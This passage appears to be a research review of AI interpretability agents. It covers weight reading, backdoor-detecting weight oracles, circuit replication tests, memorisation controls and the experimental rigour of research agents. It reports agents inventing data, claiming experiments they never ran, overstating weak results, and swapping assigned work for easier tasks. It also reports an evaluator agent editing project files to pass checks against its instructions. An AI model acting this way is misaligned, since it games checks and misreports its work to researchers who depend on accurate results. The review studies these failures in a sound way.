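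Large weights turn a unit into a switch. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) describes a network in which Claude Opus 5.5 made one unit compute tanh(1000*v*), where *v* is a car's velocity. The output is almost exactly 1 when *v* is 0.01 and almost exactly −1 when *v* is −0.01, so a reader can replace the unit with "if the car is moving right". With a weight of 0.08, the output at *v* = 0.01 would be 0.0008, and its effect on the decision would depend on the other units' outputs.

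### Networks that nobody designed

Takehi and colleagues also showed Astra four networks trained with PPO, and it named the game each one played. In the Turing Institute's replication, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game correctly 12 times out of 12, but did no better than chance when the weights were shuffled. However, the prompt labels each group of inputs, for example as "agent" or "obstacles", and each input belongs to one cell of the grid. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) uses three lines of Python to plot the size of the first-layer weights as a map of the board. The map shows Breakout's paddle as a row along the bottom and the layout of Pac-Man's maze, so a person could name most of the games too.

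Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three further games, two of which they designed, to see whether Astra could read more than the layout. Astra had no tools. It recovered the layouts well, and when one Whac-A-Mole network had learned to use only six of the nine holes, it found exactly those six. It mostly missed how the games work. In Whac-A-Mole the agent hits a mole by choosing the "do nothing" action, but Astra thought it collected moles by stepping on them. In a game about a falling asteroid, Astra never noticed that the spaceship below was firing the hazards, and it called the game Frogger in all three runs. It did better once on a shooting game where "up" and "down" fire shots. The weights for those actions were strong although the agent never left its row, so Astra inferred that the actions must do something other than move the agent.

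Kundu removed spatial layout from the input by training networks on the 128 bytes of an Atari console's memory. Claude Opus 5.5 named the game in 14 of 20 attempts, but for Pong and Breakout it did so by finding the bytes with the largest weights and matching them to memory maps it recalled. It never identified Ms. Pac-Man, for which it recalled no matching map.

Kundu's most relevant test used three small transformers, one trained on Python code, one on romanised Japanese and one on English. Claude received only the middle layers, which it could analyse with code but not run. It had to find the copying heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. It named the right head in all 15 runs by multiplying each head's weight matrices together. The copying heads had formed in ordinary training and the prompt didn't suggest the method, but both the mechanism and the method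 are standard in the research literature. Claude also looked for heads that attend to the previous token, but never found the strongest one in the Python model because it had concluded that such heads must be in the first layer. It wrongly said that all three models had been trained on English.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found the same reliance on familiar cases in image classifiers. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of pictures of vehicles and animals, partly because its output weights fall into two groups. When Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, Claude still found the two groups in their new positions but named the classes in the standard order, so all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong. In a classifier of satellite images, Claude found a feature for dark green and correctly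 linked it to the output for "trees", but labelled that output "frog".

A successful repair doesn't show that the diagnosis was right either. Astra traced the Qwen model's habit of repeating itself to one internal direction, and removing that direction raised the model's score on a maths benchmark from 7.9% to 48.1%. In Kundu's replication, Claude Opus 5.5 left that direction alone and raised the score from 6.7% to 58.1% in the best run by making the word "Wait" less likely, making the end of the reasoning more likely, and flattening the output probabilities. About a quarter to a third of the gain came from the flattening alone, which has the same effect as changing the sampling settings.

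### Planted flaws in trained networks

In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) trained networks in the ordinary way but planted known flaws through the training data. The networks, most with 433 parameters, decide whether a radiotherapy plan needs a physicist's attention under a four-rule protocol. Claude Opus 5.5 received the protocol and the weights, with no tools.

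One flaw was in the rule for escalating a plan when the spinal cord's dose limit is below the lowest achievable dose. The network learned from its training data to wait until the gap exceeded 3 Gy (gray, the unit of radiation dose). A unit that responds to this gap has a weight *w* and a bias *b*, and with the study's scaling it switches on when the gap reaches −10*b*/*w*. For example, a unit with a weight of 2 and a bias of −0.52 switches on at 2.6 Gy. Claude calculated these points, found that the units switched on too late, and repaired each of the three networks by changing one to three biases. These repairs are also interventions, since the behaviour changed as the diagnosis predicted.

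Claude named the broken rule in all 15 networks with a silenced rule or a shifted threshold, but found only one of three hidden triggers. When it had the protocol without the weights, it guessed the wrong direction for the failure, so the diagnoses came from the weights. However, each flaw it found in those 15 networks was visible in single units, and a simple statistic chosen for each type of flaw also found all 15. Claude cleared only two of five healthy networks when the researchers didn't force it to answer, and in one of the others it reported a flaw that didn't exist. Reading weights worked here when the specification was available and the mechanism didn't depend on several units together.

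### Weight oracles

A weight oracle is a language model trained to read the weights of other networks. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on transformers with about 2,000 parameters. They first trained it to predict a transformer's output from the weights and an input. When the oracle had to simulate an MLP block in one step, its accuracy stayed at 45%, the score of a classifier that ignores the MLP's weights. Accuracy reached 99% only when the oracle did the multiplications one at a time and ordinary code combined the results.

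Kabra and colleagues then trained an oracle to answer questions such as whether a network has dead neurons, and used its answers to detect backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. None of the training networks had backdoors. The oracle gave a backdoored network a higher suspicion score than a clean one about 93% of the time for the standard type of backdoor, and 81% of the time across four types. The four-type figure fell to 73% when they started training from the model that had learned to simulate networks, which suggests that detection relied on statistical traces in the weights and gained little from following the computation. Kabra and colleagues say the oracle detects correlates of backdoors and not the mechanism.

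General-purpose models have a similar limitation. When Goworek and colleagues showed Astra two small language models as plain text, in all ten runs it identified the one that had been poisoned throughout training, but it never found the trigger or described its effect.

### Reading a program or recognising one

The Breakout result may mean that language models can work out whatever program a network contains, or that they mainly recognise plans a language model would write, in weights that make the plan easy to see. The bad networks show that the agents weren't just reciting a good strategy, but language models had written those networks too. The results on trained networks look more like recognition. Claude found the well-known copying heads, missed a head that wasn't in the expected layer, and turned trees into frogs.

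This comparison isn't quite fair because the agents that decompiled Breakout had Python, while Astra had no tools for the new games and Claude had none for the image classifiers. Following 125,000 weights through a classifier in one reply may be impossible for any reader. The models are also changing quickly. *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher* (Downes, 2026) quotes the blogger Lex Toumbourou, who tested both models and found that Claude Fable 5.2 did much better than Opus 5.5.

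Ahmed proposes asking a model to calculate a network's exact output for one input. This would show whether the model can follow the arithmetic, but not whether it can identify what the network is for. Kabra and colleagues' simulator calculated exact outputs with help from code and never had to identify a network's purpose.

A more informative experiment would vary the format and the plan separately. Researchers could train an ordinary network to copy the moves of Astra's Breakout network, so that familiar behaviour came from weights in an unfamiliar format. They could also compile a randomly generated rule into sparse, large weights. An agent that failed only on the trained network would be relying on the format, and one with the opposite result would be relying on familiar plans.

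The deciding test between discovery and recognition would give an agent a network trained in the ordinary way on an unfamiliar task, such as the asteroid game, and let it use Python but not run the network. The recovered program would have to be short, because an agent could match every move by copying all the weights into a Python file, without explaining anything. The program would also have to predict the network's moves where a program written from the rules alone gets them wrong, and predict the effect of switching off the units it names. Success on several such networks would be strong evidence of discovery. If agents with the same tools kept failing on these networks but could still decompile networks that language models had written, recognition would better explain their successes.

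## Telling inference from recall and guessing

An interpretability agent can reach a correct explanation in three ways. It can infer the explanation from its experimental results, recall a published analysis it saw during training, or guess from the wording of the prompts and general knowledge of how transformers tend to work.

An agent would give nearly the same description of head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small (head 9.9), a name mover in the IOI circuit, whether it inferred, recalled or guessed the head's role. It could infer the role by observing that the head attends to the right name and finding that patching it changes the answer. It could recall that Wang and colleagues listed 9.9 as a name mover. Or it could guess, reasoning that a model that ends a sentence with a name from earlier in the text needs some late component to copy that name.

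An agent cannot recall a published answer for a network that nobody has analysed, and a guess will be right only if the mechanism is the one people would expect. An agent's score on a published circuit is therefore a good guide to its performance on new circuits only if the score reflects inference.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, prove that nobody can tell from a single run how an agent reached its answer. They study agents that analyse biological data, but the argument is general. For any run that ends in the right answer, it is possible to define two agents that would produce exactly that run but respond differently if the data changed. Anyone who sees only the original run has to give both agents the same score, even after reading every step. In one of the study's runs, the researchers deleted the gene that identifies endothelial cells from a dataset,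 then asked the agent to name it. The agent noted that the gene PECAM1 was missing, answered PECAM1 anyway, and got full marks.

### A replication test on six circuits

A replication test scores an agent by its agreement with a published human analysis. Researchers also use such tests in other sciences; for example, *ReplicationBench* (2025) asks agents to reproduce astrophysics papers. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that memorised answers particularly threaten replication tests because the source papers are very likely in the training data.

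In March 2026, Haklay and colleagues ran a replication test on six published circuit analyses:

| Task | Model | What the model has to produce | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | The name that occurs only once | 18 heads | 6 |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | The name that occurs only once | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | An end year later than the start year | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
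| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | The third letter of an acronym | 8 heads | 3 |
| Coloured objects | GPT-2 Medium | The colour of an object listed earlier | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | LLaMA-7B | The object in a given box | 64 heads | 4 |

The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model. It received the components of each circuit and studied them one at a time. For each component, it started with 20 example prompts, the token position to examine, and attention patterns and logit-lens results for ten of the prompts. In each round, it analysed the latest results, proposed several hypotheses and chose new experiments. It could inspect attention patterns, apply the logit lens, patch activations and write its own prompts. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components by function, using only their descriptions and the accompanying summaries of evidence.

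Three measures compare the results with the published analysis:

- Component functionality accuracy. GPT-5 reads the agent's description of a component and picks the published group description that fits it best. The score is the share of components for which it picks the right group.
- Cluster functionality accuracy. GPT-5 does the same with the agent's description of each group. If it matches a group to the name movers, and three of the group's four heads are name movers, that group scores 0.75. The final score is the average over groups.
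- Component assignment accuracy. This measure ignores the descriptions. It pairs the agent's groups with the published ones in whatever way puts the most components in corresponding groups, then gives the share of components that match.

Haklay and colleagues analysed every component three times and grouped the results of each analysis five times. Agreement with the published accounts was fairly high but usually not perfect, and the agent did about as well as the one-shot labeller. As with Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent, the tie might mean that choosing experiments adds little, or that the score can't measure what it adds.

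High scores are also easier to get than they appear. GPT-5 chooses among two to seven descriptions, so a vague account can count as correct if nothing else fits better. In the entity-tracking circuit, 40 of the 64 heads belong to one group, which fetches the object from the box in question. An agent that gave every head this description would be right about 62.5% of them. In the greater-than circuit, one group contains all the MLPs and the other contains all the heads, so the type of component is enough to tell them apart. The system also groups components separately for each token position, which separates some of the published groups before Claude compares any descriptions.

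### Published labels that don't always fit

Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples of general text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. This is far more often than chance would produce in a long text, so the label has some basis, but it doesn't describe what the head does most of the time. The head may behave more regularly on IOI sentences than on general text. Either way, an agent whose description covered the other 58% would be marked wrong in a replication test.

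They also ran three checks on the 40 heads in the entity-tracking circuit that supposedly fetch the object, using 500 examples. If that label fitted every head, each head's strongest attention should usually fall on the correct object. The rate ranged from 2% to 90%, and only 12 of the 40 heads exceeded 50%. In the second check, the logit lens ranked a wrong object from the prompt first in 66% of the examples for one head. The third check was more favourable to the published account, because patching in a head's value from a different prompt seldom made the correct object more likely, so the heads' original values rarely made it less likely. The label seems to describe the group's overall contribution better than it describes many of the individual heads.

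A replication test also does not reward good experiments. While studying head 9.9, the agent tried sentences with other verbs, such as "talked to", and sentences about companies instead of people. It concluded that the head handles people's names but not companies. The one-shot labeller could not have discovered this, yet both descriptions could receive the same score.

The score can also miss errors. In its final account, the agent said that head 9.9 identifies the recipient, while Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the wrong name. GPT-5 only has to pick the closest of six descriptions, so this difference may not lower the score.

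### Reciting the IOI circuit from memory

To test for recall, Haklay and colleagues gave Claude the name of the IOI circuit and one example sentence, then asked what it knew, without letting it run experiments or search the web. Claude named the heads by layer and number and said what each group does. It put 16 of the 18 heads on the reference list in the right group. It left out the two negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to, and wrongly added two heads to the group that detects repeated names.

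An agent that repeated this answer could therefore score up to 89% on component functionality without running an experiment. Each prompt included the layer and head being studied, so the agent had enough information to recall the answer.

GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the published role of six of the 18 heads. The agent's descriptions sometimes name the head, as its summary for 9.9 does. If GPT-5 saw the number, it could have matched the description to the right group partly from memory.

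Recall was hard to notice in the agent's work. Claude never said during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most descriptions didn't use the original paper's terms. One exception was the one-shot labeller's description of head 9.9, which mentioned a "name mover" pattern. Neither system reproduced the published analysis perfectly, although Claude could recite most of it. Claude evidently didn't copy its answers straight from memory, but memory may still have influenced them.

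*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes another agent that replicated the IOI analysis and wrote that its results "strongly supported" its conclusion, although its circuit had a performance of −4.2%. The paper suggests memorised findings as a possible cause.

### Guessing the entity-tracking algorithm

Recall seems less likely for the entity-tracking circuit. The prompts list the contents of several boxes and end with a phrase such as "Box Z contains the". When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about this circuit, it said in every attempt that it didn't recognise it. It often went on to suggest how such a circuit would have to work:

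1. Early heads link each object to its box.
2. Middle heads copy this information to places where later heads can use it.
3. Other heads recognise the final phrase as a question about Box Z and find where the text mentioned that box.
4. Late heads copy the object from there.

The published account has the same general outline, and its largest group of heads performs the last step. But its middle stages pass along the position of the correct object, which the later heads use to find it, whereas Claude suggested that they copy information about the object itself. Claude also placed the late heads in layers 8 to 11, as if the model had 12 layers, but the heads that fetch the object are in layers 14 to 29. A judge choosing among four descriptions could accept the outline without these details, but a researcher who wanted to change the network's behaviour would need them.

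This case may still involve some recall. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which ran a similar memory check on GPT-4o, notes that failing to elicit a result doesn't prove that it was absent from the training data or that it couldn't affect answers to another prompt. A memory check can therefore show that a model knows the answer, but a failed check is little evidence that it doesn't.

Good guesses are a problem for other interpretability methods too. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examined methods in which one language model describes another's activations in words. It got strong results on a commonly used test without access to the second model's internals. The descriptions often reflected the describing model's knowledge of the world, and might reveal little about the second model.

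One control is to score explanations written without any experiments, which can reflect only recall and guessing. Another, which Méloux and colleagues recommend for interpretability methods in general, is to repeat the analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights. If an agent still finds attention heads that fetch objects, its descriptions can't come from what the network learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that trained and random networks scored similarly on a common test of feature labels.

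### Mixing noise into the results

Haklay and colleagues tested the role of memory by corrupting the evidence. When either system was due to receive an experimental result on the IOI task, they shuffled a copy of the numbers and returned a mixture:

(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

The system receives the true result at α = 0 and only shuffled numbers at α = 1. A system that answered purely from memory should score about the same at every value of α.

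Suppose a head looks back over a sentence of 11 tokens and gives 0.80 of its attention to the right name and 0.02 to each of the other ten tokens. Shuffling moves the 0.80 to another token at random. The mixtures look like this:

| Token | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.7 | α = 0.9 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right name | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| The token that received the 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
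| Each other token | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Both systems' scores barely changed up to α = 0.7 and fell substantially at higher values. Repeating the test with other random seeds gave similar curves.

The steady scores in the flat part of the curve could come from good inference or from memory. At α = 0.7, the false peak in the example is more than twice as high as the true one. But if each result has its own shuffle, the false peak lands on a different token in each sentence, while the right name gets 0.25 every time. A system that compares ten sentences could therefore still work out what the head does.

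The fall above 0.7 is more informative, because it would not have happened if the systems had ignored their experiments and recited the published circuit. Haklay and colleagues conclude that memorisation alone can't explain the results.

Memory may still have mattered when the results were clean. Claude could recognize the name movers from a clear attention pattern, then fill in the rest from the published account. Noise would remove that cue as well as the evidence, so scores would fall in this case too. The agent also had instructions to base its conclusions only on experimental results. If it followed them, it might have reported what the noise seemed to show even if it remembered a better answer. The noise test covered only the IOI task, so it doesn't measure how much of the entity-tracking score came from guessing.

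### Reversing the evidence

A reversal makes the evidence support a different answer, unlike noise, which makes it less clear. Zhang and Li used reversals on 18 questions about single-cell biology. They made one version of each dataset without the evidence for the correct answer and another where the evidence supported a different option. Before running the agents, they used a statistical check to confirm that each edit had worked.

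Agents running on three Claude models, including Opus 5.5 from September 2026, answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. When the evidence was reversed to point to another option, they chose that option in 61% of runs. The study's full standard, met in 41% of runs, requires an agent to answer correctly on the original data, change its answer or give a warning when the evidence is missing, and give the new answer when the evidence is reversed. Among the correct runs that fell short, about as many fit a pattern of recall as fit a pattern of ruling out the other options.

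In most runs that kept the old answer after a reversal, the agent never mentioned that the data conflicted with well-known biology, which a scientist might reasonably treat as a reason to distrust the data. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) found related behaviour in eight scientific fields, where agents ignored evidence in 68% of more than 25,000 runs.

Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks. Accuracy without data dropped from 87% to 27%, close to chance, but accuracy with data hardly changed. The agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. They could already analyse the data when they saw the real names, but what they knew about the genes seems to have interfered.

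Researchers could adapt both methods to circuits. To reverse the evidence, they could swap the results the agent receives for head 9.9, a name mover, and head 7.3, an S-inhibition head. An agent that infers would then describe 9.9 as an S-inhibition head, while one that recalls would still call it a name mover. To hide the names, they could renumber the heads and omit the model's name. The sentences would still reveal the IOI task, so renumbering would block recall of particular heads but not of the general algorithm.

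### Answers that nobody has published

Researchers can also choose targets that no model could have memorised. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, asked 14 language models to write down 118 published scientific formulas before seeing any data. Eleven of the formulas were remembered by every model, and 46 were remembered by none. The researchers then added new terms to the formulas, built simulators that followed the altered laws, and let the models run experiments in the simulators.

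The models recovered the published part of the law in 92% of cases when they all remembered the formula, and in 61% when none did. They recovered the complete altered law in only 12–13% of cases, whether or not they remembered the original. Memory apparently helped only with the published part. The best model, GPT-6, recovered the complete law in 42% of all cases and in 39% of those where no model remembered the formula, which shows that some inference of this kind is possible.

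In interpretability, the nearest equivalent is the compiled circuits that Khan and colleagues used. Another option is to test agents on analyses published after the backbone model's training ended. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) compared how well agents rediscovered findings from before and after each model's cutoff, separating easy tasks from hard ones, and found no strong sign of memorisation. This check is rough because cutoff dates are approximate and the groups of papers were small. Even with newer papers, an agent could guess the answer if the reported mechanism is one a knowledgeable reader would expect.

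### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure based on exchanging heads' weights, which doesn't use the published answer. If two heads have the same function, exchanging their weights should have little effect on the model's output. Heads in a group with a shared function should therefore be more interchangeable with each other than with heads outside the group.

An attention head has two sets of weights. The key and query weights (KQ) determine which positions it attends to, and the output and value weights (OV) determine what information it moves from them. For each pair of heads, the researchers swapped the KQ weights, measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed, and then did the same for the OV weights. The distance between heads *h*₁ and *h*₂ is the average of the two changes:

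dist(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½ (√JSD for the KQ swap + √JSD for the OV swap)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. The researchers used 40 examples of each task. In the IOI circuit, name mover 10.0 was closer to the other name movers than to heads from other groups, as expected from the published account.

A silhouette score then measures how well a grouping fits these distances. For each head, let *a* be its average distance to the other heads in its group and *b* its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's score is

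(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

and the grouping's score is the average over all heads. The maximum is 1, and a negative score means that heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own.

Suppose head P is 0.1 from head Q, 0.4 from R and 0.5 from S. If we group P with Q, and R with S, then *a* = 0.1 and *b* = (0.4 + 0.5)/2 = 0.45, so P scores 0.35/0.45 ≈ 0.78. If we group P with R instead, and Q with S, then *a* = 0.4 and *b* = (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.3, so P scores −0.1/0.4 = −0.25.

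The silhouette scores on five of the tasks were:

| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run | One-shot, average | One-shot, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
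| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

The greater-than circuit is missing, probably because its heads all belong to one published group and there is no second group to compare them with.

The agent's groups were clearly better than random ones, but on average no better than the one-shot labeller's, and they were usually worse than the experts'. Some of the advantage over random groups may come from first sorting heads by token position, which apparently wasn't done for the random groups. The best runs scored high on acronyms, but each of those scores is the highest of 15 on a circuit with only eight heads.

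Even the experts' groups scored only 0.02 to 0.21, so this measure does not sharply separate the published groups. This may be partly because two heads can do the same kind of job without being interchangeable. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that several heads in a small language model share the work of attending to the previous token, and that this behaviour moves information through non-overlapping subspaces. If two heads both copy from the previous token but write the result in different directions, later components may not be able to use the output after the heads are swapped.

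The opposite error is also possible. If two heads both have little effect on the output, swapping them will change little, so the distance between them will be small even if they do different things.

In four of the five tasks, groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree more with the experts' groups. The rank correlation in those four (Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship) was between 0.32 and 0.74. In the fifth, IOI in Pythia-160M, it was only 0.03. The silhouette score may therefore help a researcher choose among several runs when there is no published analysis for comparison.

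It doesn't detect recall, though. An agent that recited the experts' groups for the IOI circuit would get the experts' score of 0.21, well above the 0.03 that the tested agent averaged with its experiments.

The measure also does not check what the agent wrote about each group. Suppose an agent puts the name movers in one group and the S-inhibition heads in another but swaps their descriptions. The distances and the silhouette score would stay the same, although both descriptions would be wrong. To catch this error, someone would have to test the descriptions, for instance with Wang and colleagues' check that name movers copy the name they attend to.

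## Whether an agent's experiments test its hypothesis

Interpretability agents usually report that they tested their descriptions. An experiment really tests a hypothesis only if it meets three conditions:

- The hypothesis predicts a result that its rivals don't.
- The agent runs the experiment that it describes.
- A failed prediction changes the conclusion.

Agents have claimed support for hypotheses that their experiments didn't provide. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) describes an agent that "validated" an IOI-style circuit only by checking whether a component was on the list it had started with. This check would pass whatever the components computed. Tan also found agents that claimed to have run ablations that weren't in their code. Another agent, studying how a model handles unanswerable questions, claimed that its circuit was important even though removing it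 had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends asking about every result, even a welcome one, what the evidence would look like if the hypothesis were wrong. It adds that people also rarely ask this without training.

Suppose an agent's hypothesis and its only rival are equally likely. The agent removes a component and performance falls, which had a 95% chance of happening under the hypothesis. If it also had a 90% chance under the rival, the hypothesis is now 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51% likely, so the agent has learned almost nothing. Even ten independent experiments with these same odds, all showing a drop, would raise the probability to only 63%. If the chance under the rival was instead 10%, a single experiment would raise it to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10) ≈ 90%.

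### Rerunning the research

Tan's group built MechEvalAgent, which checks interpretability research by running the code as well as reading the report. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues described it in February 2026 in *The Story is Not the Science*. It takes a project's plan, code, data, report and a walkthrough of the code. Several agents built on Claude Code then work through a checklist of pass-or-fail items in three areas:

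- Coherence. They check whether the conclusions match the recorded results, whether the code carries out the plan, whether the effects are large enough to matter, and whether the report justifies its main choices and gives measures of uncertainty. If an agent did the research, they also check whether it followed its instructions.
- Reproducibility. They check whether the code runs and calculates what it should. A fresh agent then repeats the work without seeing the report, so that it can't copy the conclusions, and another agent compares the two sets of results. The numbers have to agree within 5%.
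- Generalisability. They check whether the finding holds for at least one new input and one new model, and whether any new method works on a similar task.

Bai and colleagues evaluated 30 projects. Agents produced 20 of them, ten by replicating published analyses and ten by exploring open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The other ten were code repositories from human researchers' papers. MechEvalAgent assessed each project three times, and an item counted as a pass only if it passed in all three assessments.

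More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility item, and 80% failed at least one coherence item. A single block of code that crashes or repeats another block is enough for a failure, so these rates are less alarming than they sound. The human projects did only slightly better overall, passing 78.9% of items compared with 75.0% for the agents' replications and 75.7% for their open-ended work. The difference was much larger in statistics, where 60% of the human projects and none of the agents' projects passed the item on reporting uncertainty.

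Running the code exposed problems that weren't apparent from the reports. In one replication, an agent reported a correlation of 0.66 as its measure of how well its circuit worked. MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The results differed because the agent's code had used only the first 20 examples, which its report didn't mention. The correct number was more favourable, but the agent hadn't run the experiment it described, and the human reviewer didn't notice. One of the human repositories lacked the code for two sets of experiments that its paper reported.

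### How far to trust MechEvalAgent

Three members of the research team applied the same checklist by hand, with one person reviewing each project. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures these reviewers identified, plus 51 they had missed. It agreed with the reviewers on more than 80% of items. Versions that could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreed with them on only about 45%, largely because these versions marked too many items as failed.

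The 80% agreement figure is not very informative. With about 20 items per project, the reviewers made roughly 600 judgements. If each of the 87 failures they identified was one item, they passed about 85% of items, and an evaluator that passed everything would have agreed with them that often. The number of failures found is better evidence that MechEvalAgent works.

Some of the 51 extra failures were real, such as the missing examples behind the 0.66 figure. Others probably reflect different readings of the checklist, since MechEvalAgent and the reviewers agreed only 30–40% of the time on whether code was redundant. The reviewers rated MechEvalAgent's explanations above 4.7 out of 5, but they were judging their own team's system.

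The reviewers also caught errors that MechEvalAgent missed. For example, one agent reported that a neuron had an average effect of +0.13 across a set of multilingual tasks, but the number came from the translation task alone. But the reviewers averaged 2.2 hours per project, while MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour for projects by agents and about an hour for projects by humans.

MechEvalAgent also cheated in early runs, sometimes editing a project's files to justify a pass although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues restricted its access and tracked changes to the files, but it still tended to exploit ambiguities in the checklist to pass an item. Chenhao Tan acknowledged that the group didn't know how to evaluate MechEvalAgent. Comparing it with human reviewers only partly solves this problem if those reviewers overlook dozens of failures. Planting errors in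 sound projects would be a more reliable test because, as with compiled circuits, the correct answers would be known in advance.

The checklist covers whether the agent ran the experiment it described and whether its conclusion fits the results. It has no item on whether a rival hypothesis predicts the same result, so an agent could plan an uninformative ablation, run it correctly, report it honestly and still pass.

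### Lessons from using agents in research

In October 2025, after using research agents for several months, the interpretability company Goodfire published *You and Your Research Agent*, which explains why experiments are harder for agents than software development. An agent writing software can keep changing its code until the tests pass, but an agent running an experiment has no comparable way to know whether its conclusion is right, when to accept a negative result, or when a result is too good to be true. Agents also have far more examples of good software to learn from than of good experiments.

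The most useful tool Goodfire gave its agents was a Jupyter notebook, which keeps code, results and notes in one document and holds data in memory between steps. An agent can load a large model once and fix a mistake by rerunning a single step. With ordinary scripts, agents had to reload everything after each error and left behind many nearly identical files. A notebook also gives people a record of the work to check. Goodfire released its notebook tool, Scribe, which MechEvalAgent uses.

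The notebook didn't make the agents more sceptical. Goodfire found that they were biased towards optimism in several ways:

- They took shortcuts. An agent that couldn't download a dataset might invent data and plot the trend it expected to find.
- They presented weak results as positive. One agent called an F1 score of 0.5 "meaningful signal". F1 combines how many of the positive cases a classifier finds with how many of its positive answers are right. If half the cases are positive, answering "yes" every time scores 0.67, so 0.5 may mean that there is no signal at all.
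- They mistook bugs for breakthroughs, for example by accepting 100% accuracy at face value.

An agent that invents data does not test its hypothesis, because it has not run the experiment it describes. Presenting a weak result as positive also undermines the test, because a failed prediction then cannot change the conclusion.

Goodfire expected many of these habits to disappear as models improved, but later accounts describe similar ones. *Agon* (2026) describes an automated research system for many fields that would announce a confirmed hypothesis when the results were indistinguishable from noise. In one case it reported learning because a measure of training error had fallen from 0.37 to 0.09, although the system it had trained still failed every time. In *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet* (2026), Trehan and Chopra tried to produce four machine-learning papers with agents. Three attempts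 failed, and one recurring problem was that the code drifted from the plan when the agents had trouble getting it to work.

*Into the Unknown* (2026) reports a larger review, in which researchers read the records of 64 attempts by nine agents to solve open scientific problems. The agents accepted results despite contradictory evidence, noted that they had missed a requirement instead of trying to meet it, and replaced the assigned work with easier comparisons. They had no time limit and could retry up to five times, so lack of time doesn't explain these failures.

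Goodfire now sells a research agent called Silico. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, a 2026 interview with Goodfire's technology chief, Dan Balsam, describes how the company's researchers wrote their own judgement into Silico's instructions and designed its interface to let users trace where results come from. Balsam compares the user to a professor supervising a hundred graduate students, which suggests that people still do much of the checking. The interview includes no measurements of Silico's reliability.

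### Looking for evidence against a guess

These accounts don't show whether people would do better. Psychologists have a standard experiment for studying how people test hypotheses. In 1960, Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule. They had to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted.

The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Suppose someone guesses "even numbers that go up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12. The answer is yes, as it would be if the guess were right. Trying 1, 2, 3 also gets a yes, which shows that the guess is wrong because those numbers don't fit it.

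Six people got the rule right the first time they announced one, and 21 got it eventually. The six averaged 1.79 tests that contradicted their current guess for every test that fitted it. Those whose first announcement was wrong averaged 0.24.

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a version of this task to eight language models. Each game began with three numbers that fitted four possible rules, such as "all prime" and "contains a prime". The model then had 45 turns, and on each it guessed the rule and tested a new set of numbers. Each model played 80 games, and the three Qwen3 models played both with and without written-out reasoning.

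Every model preferred tests that fitted its guess. The ratio of contradicting to fitting tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, and models with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often. Success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's figure isn't really comparable to the 72% of Wason's participants who eventually succeeded, because those participants all faced one rule and heard whether the rules they announced were right.

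An agent's success depends on more than looking for contradictions. When Qwen3-32B used reasoning, its success rate rose from 33% to 41% even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

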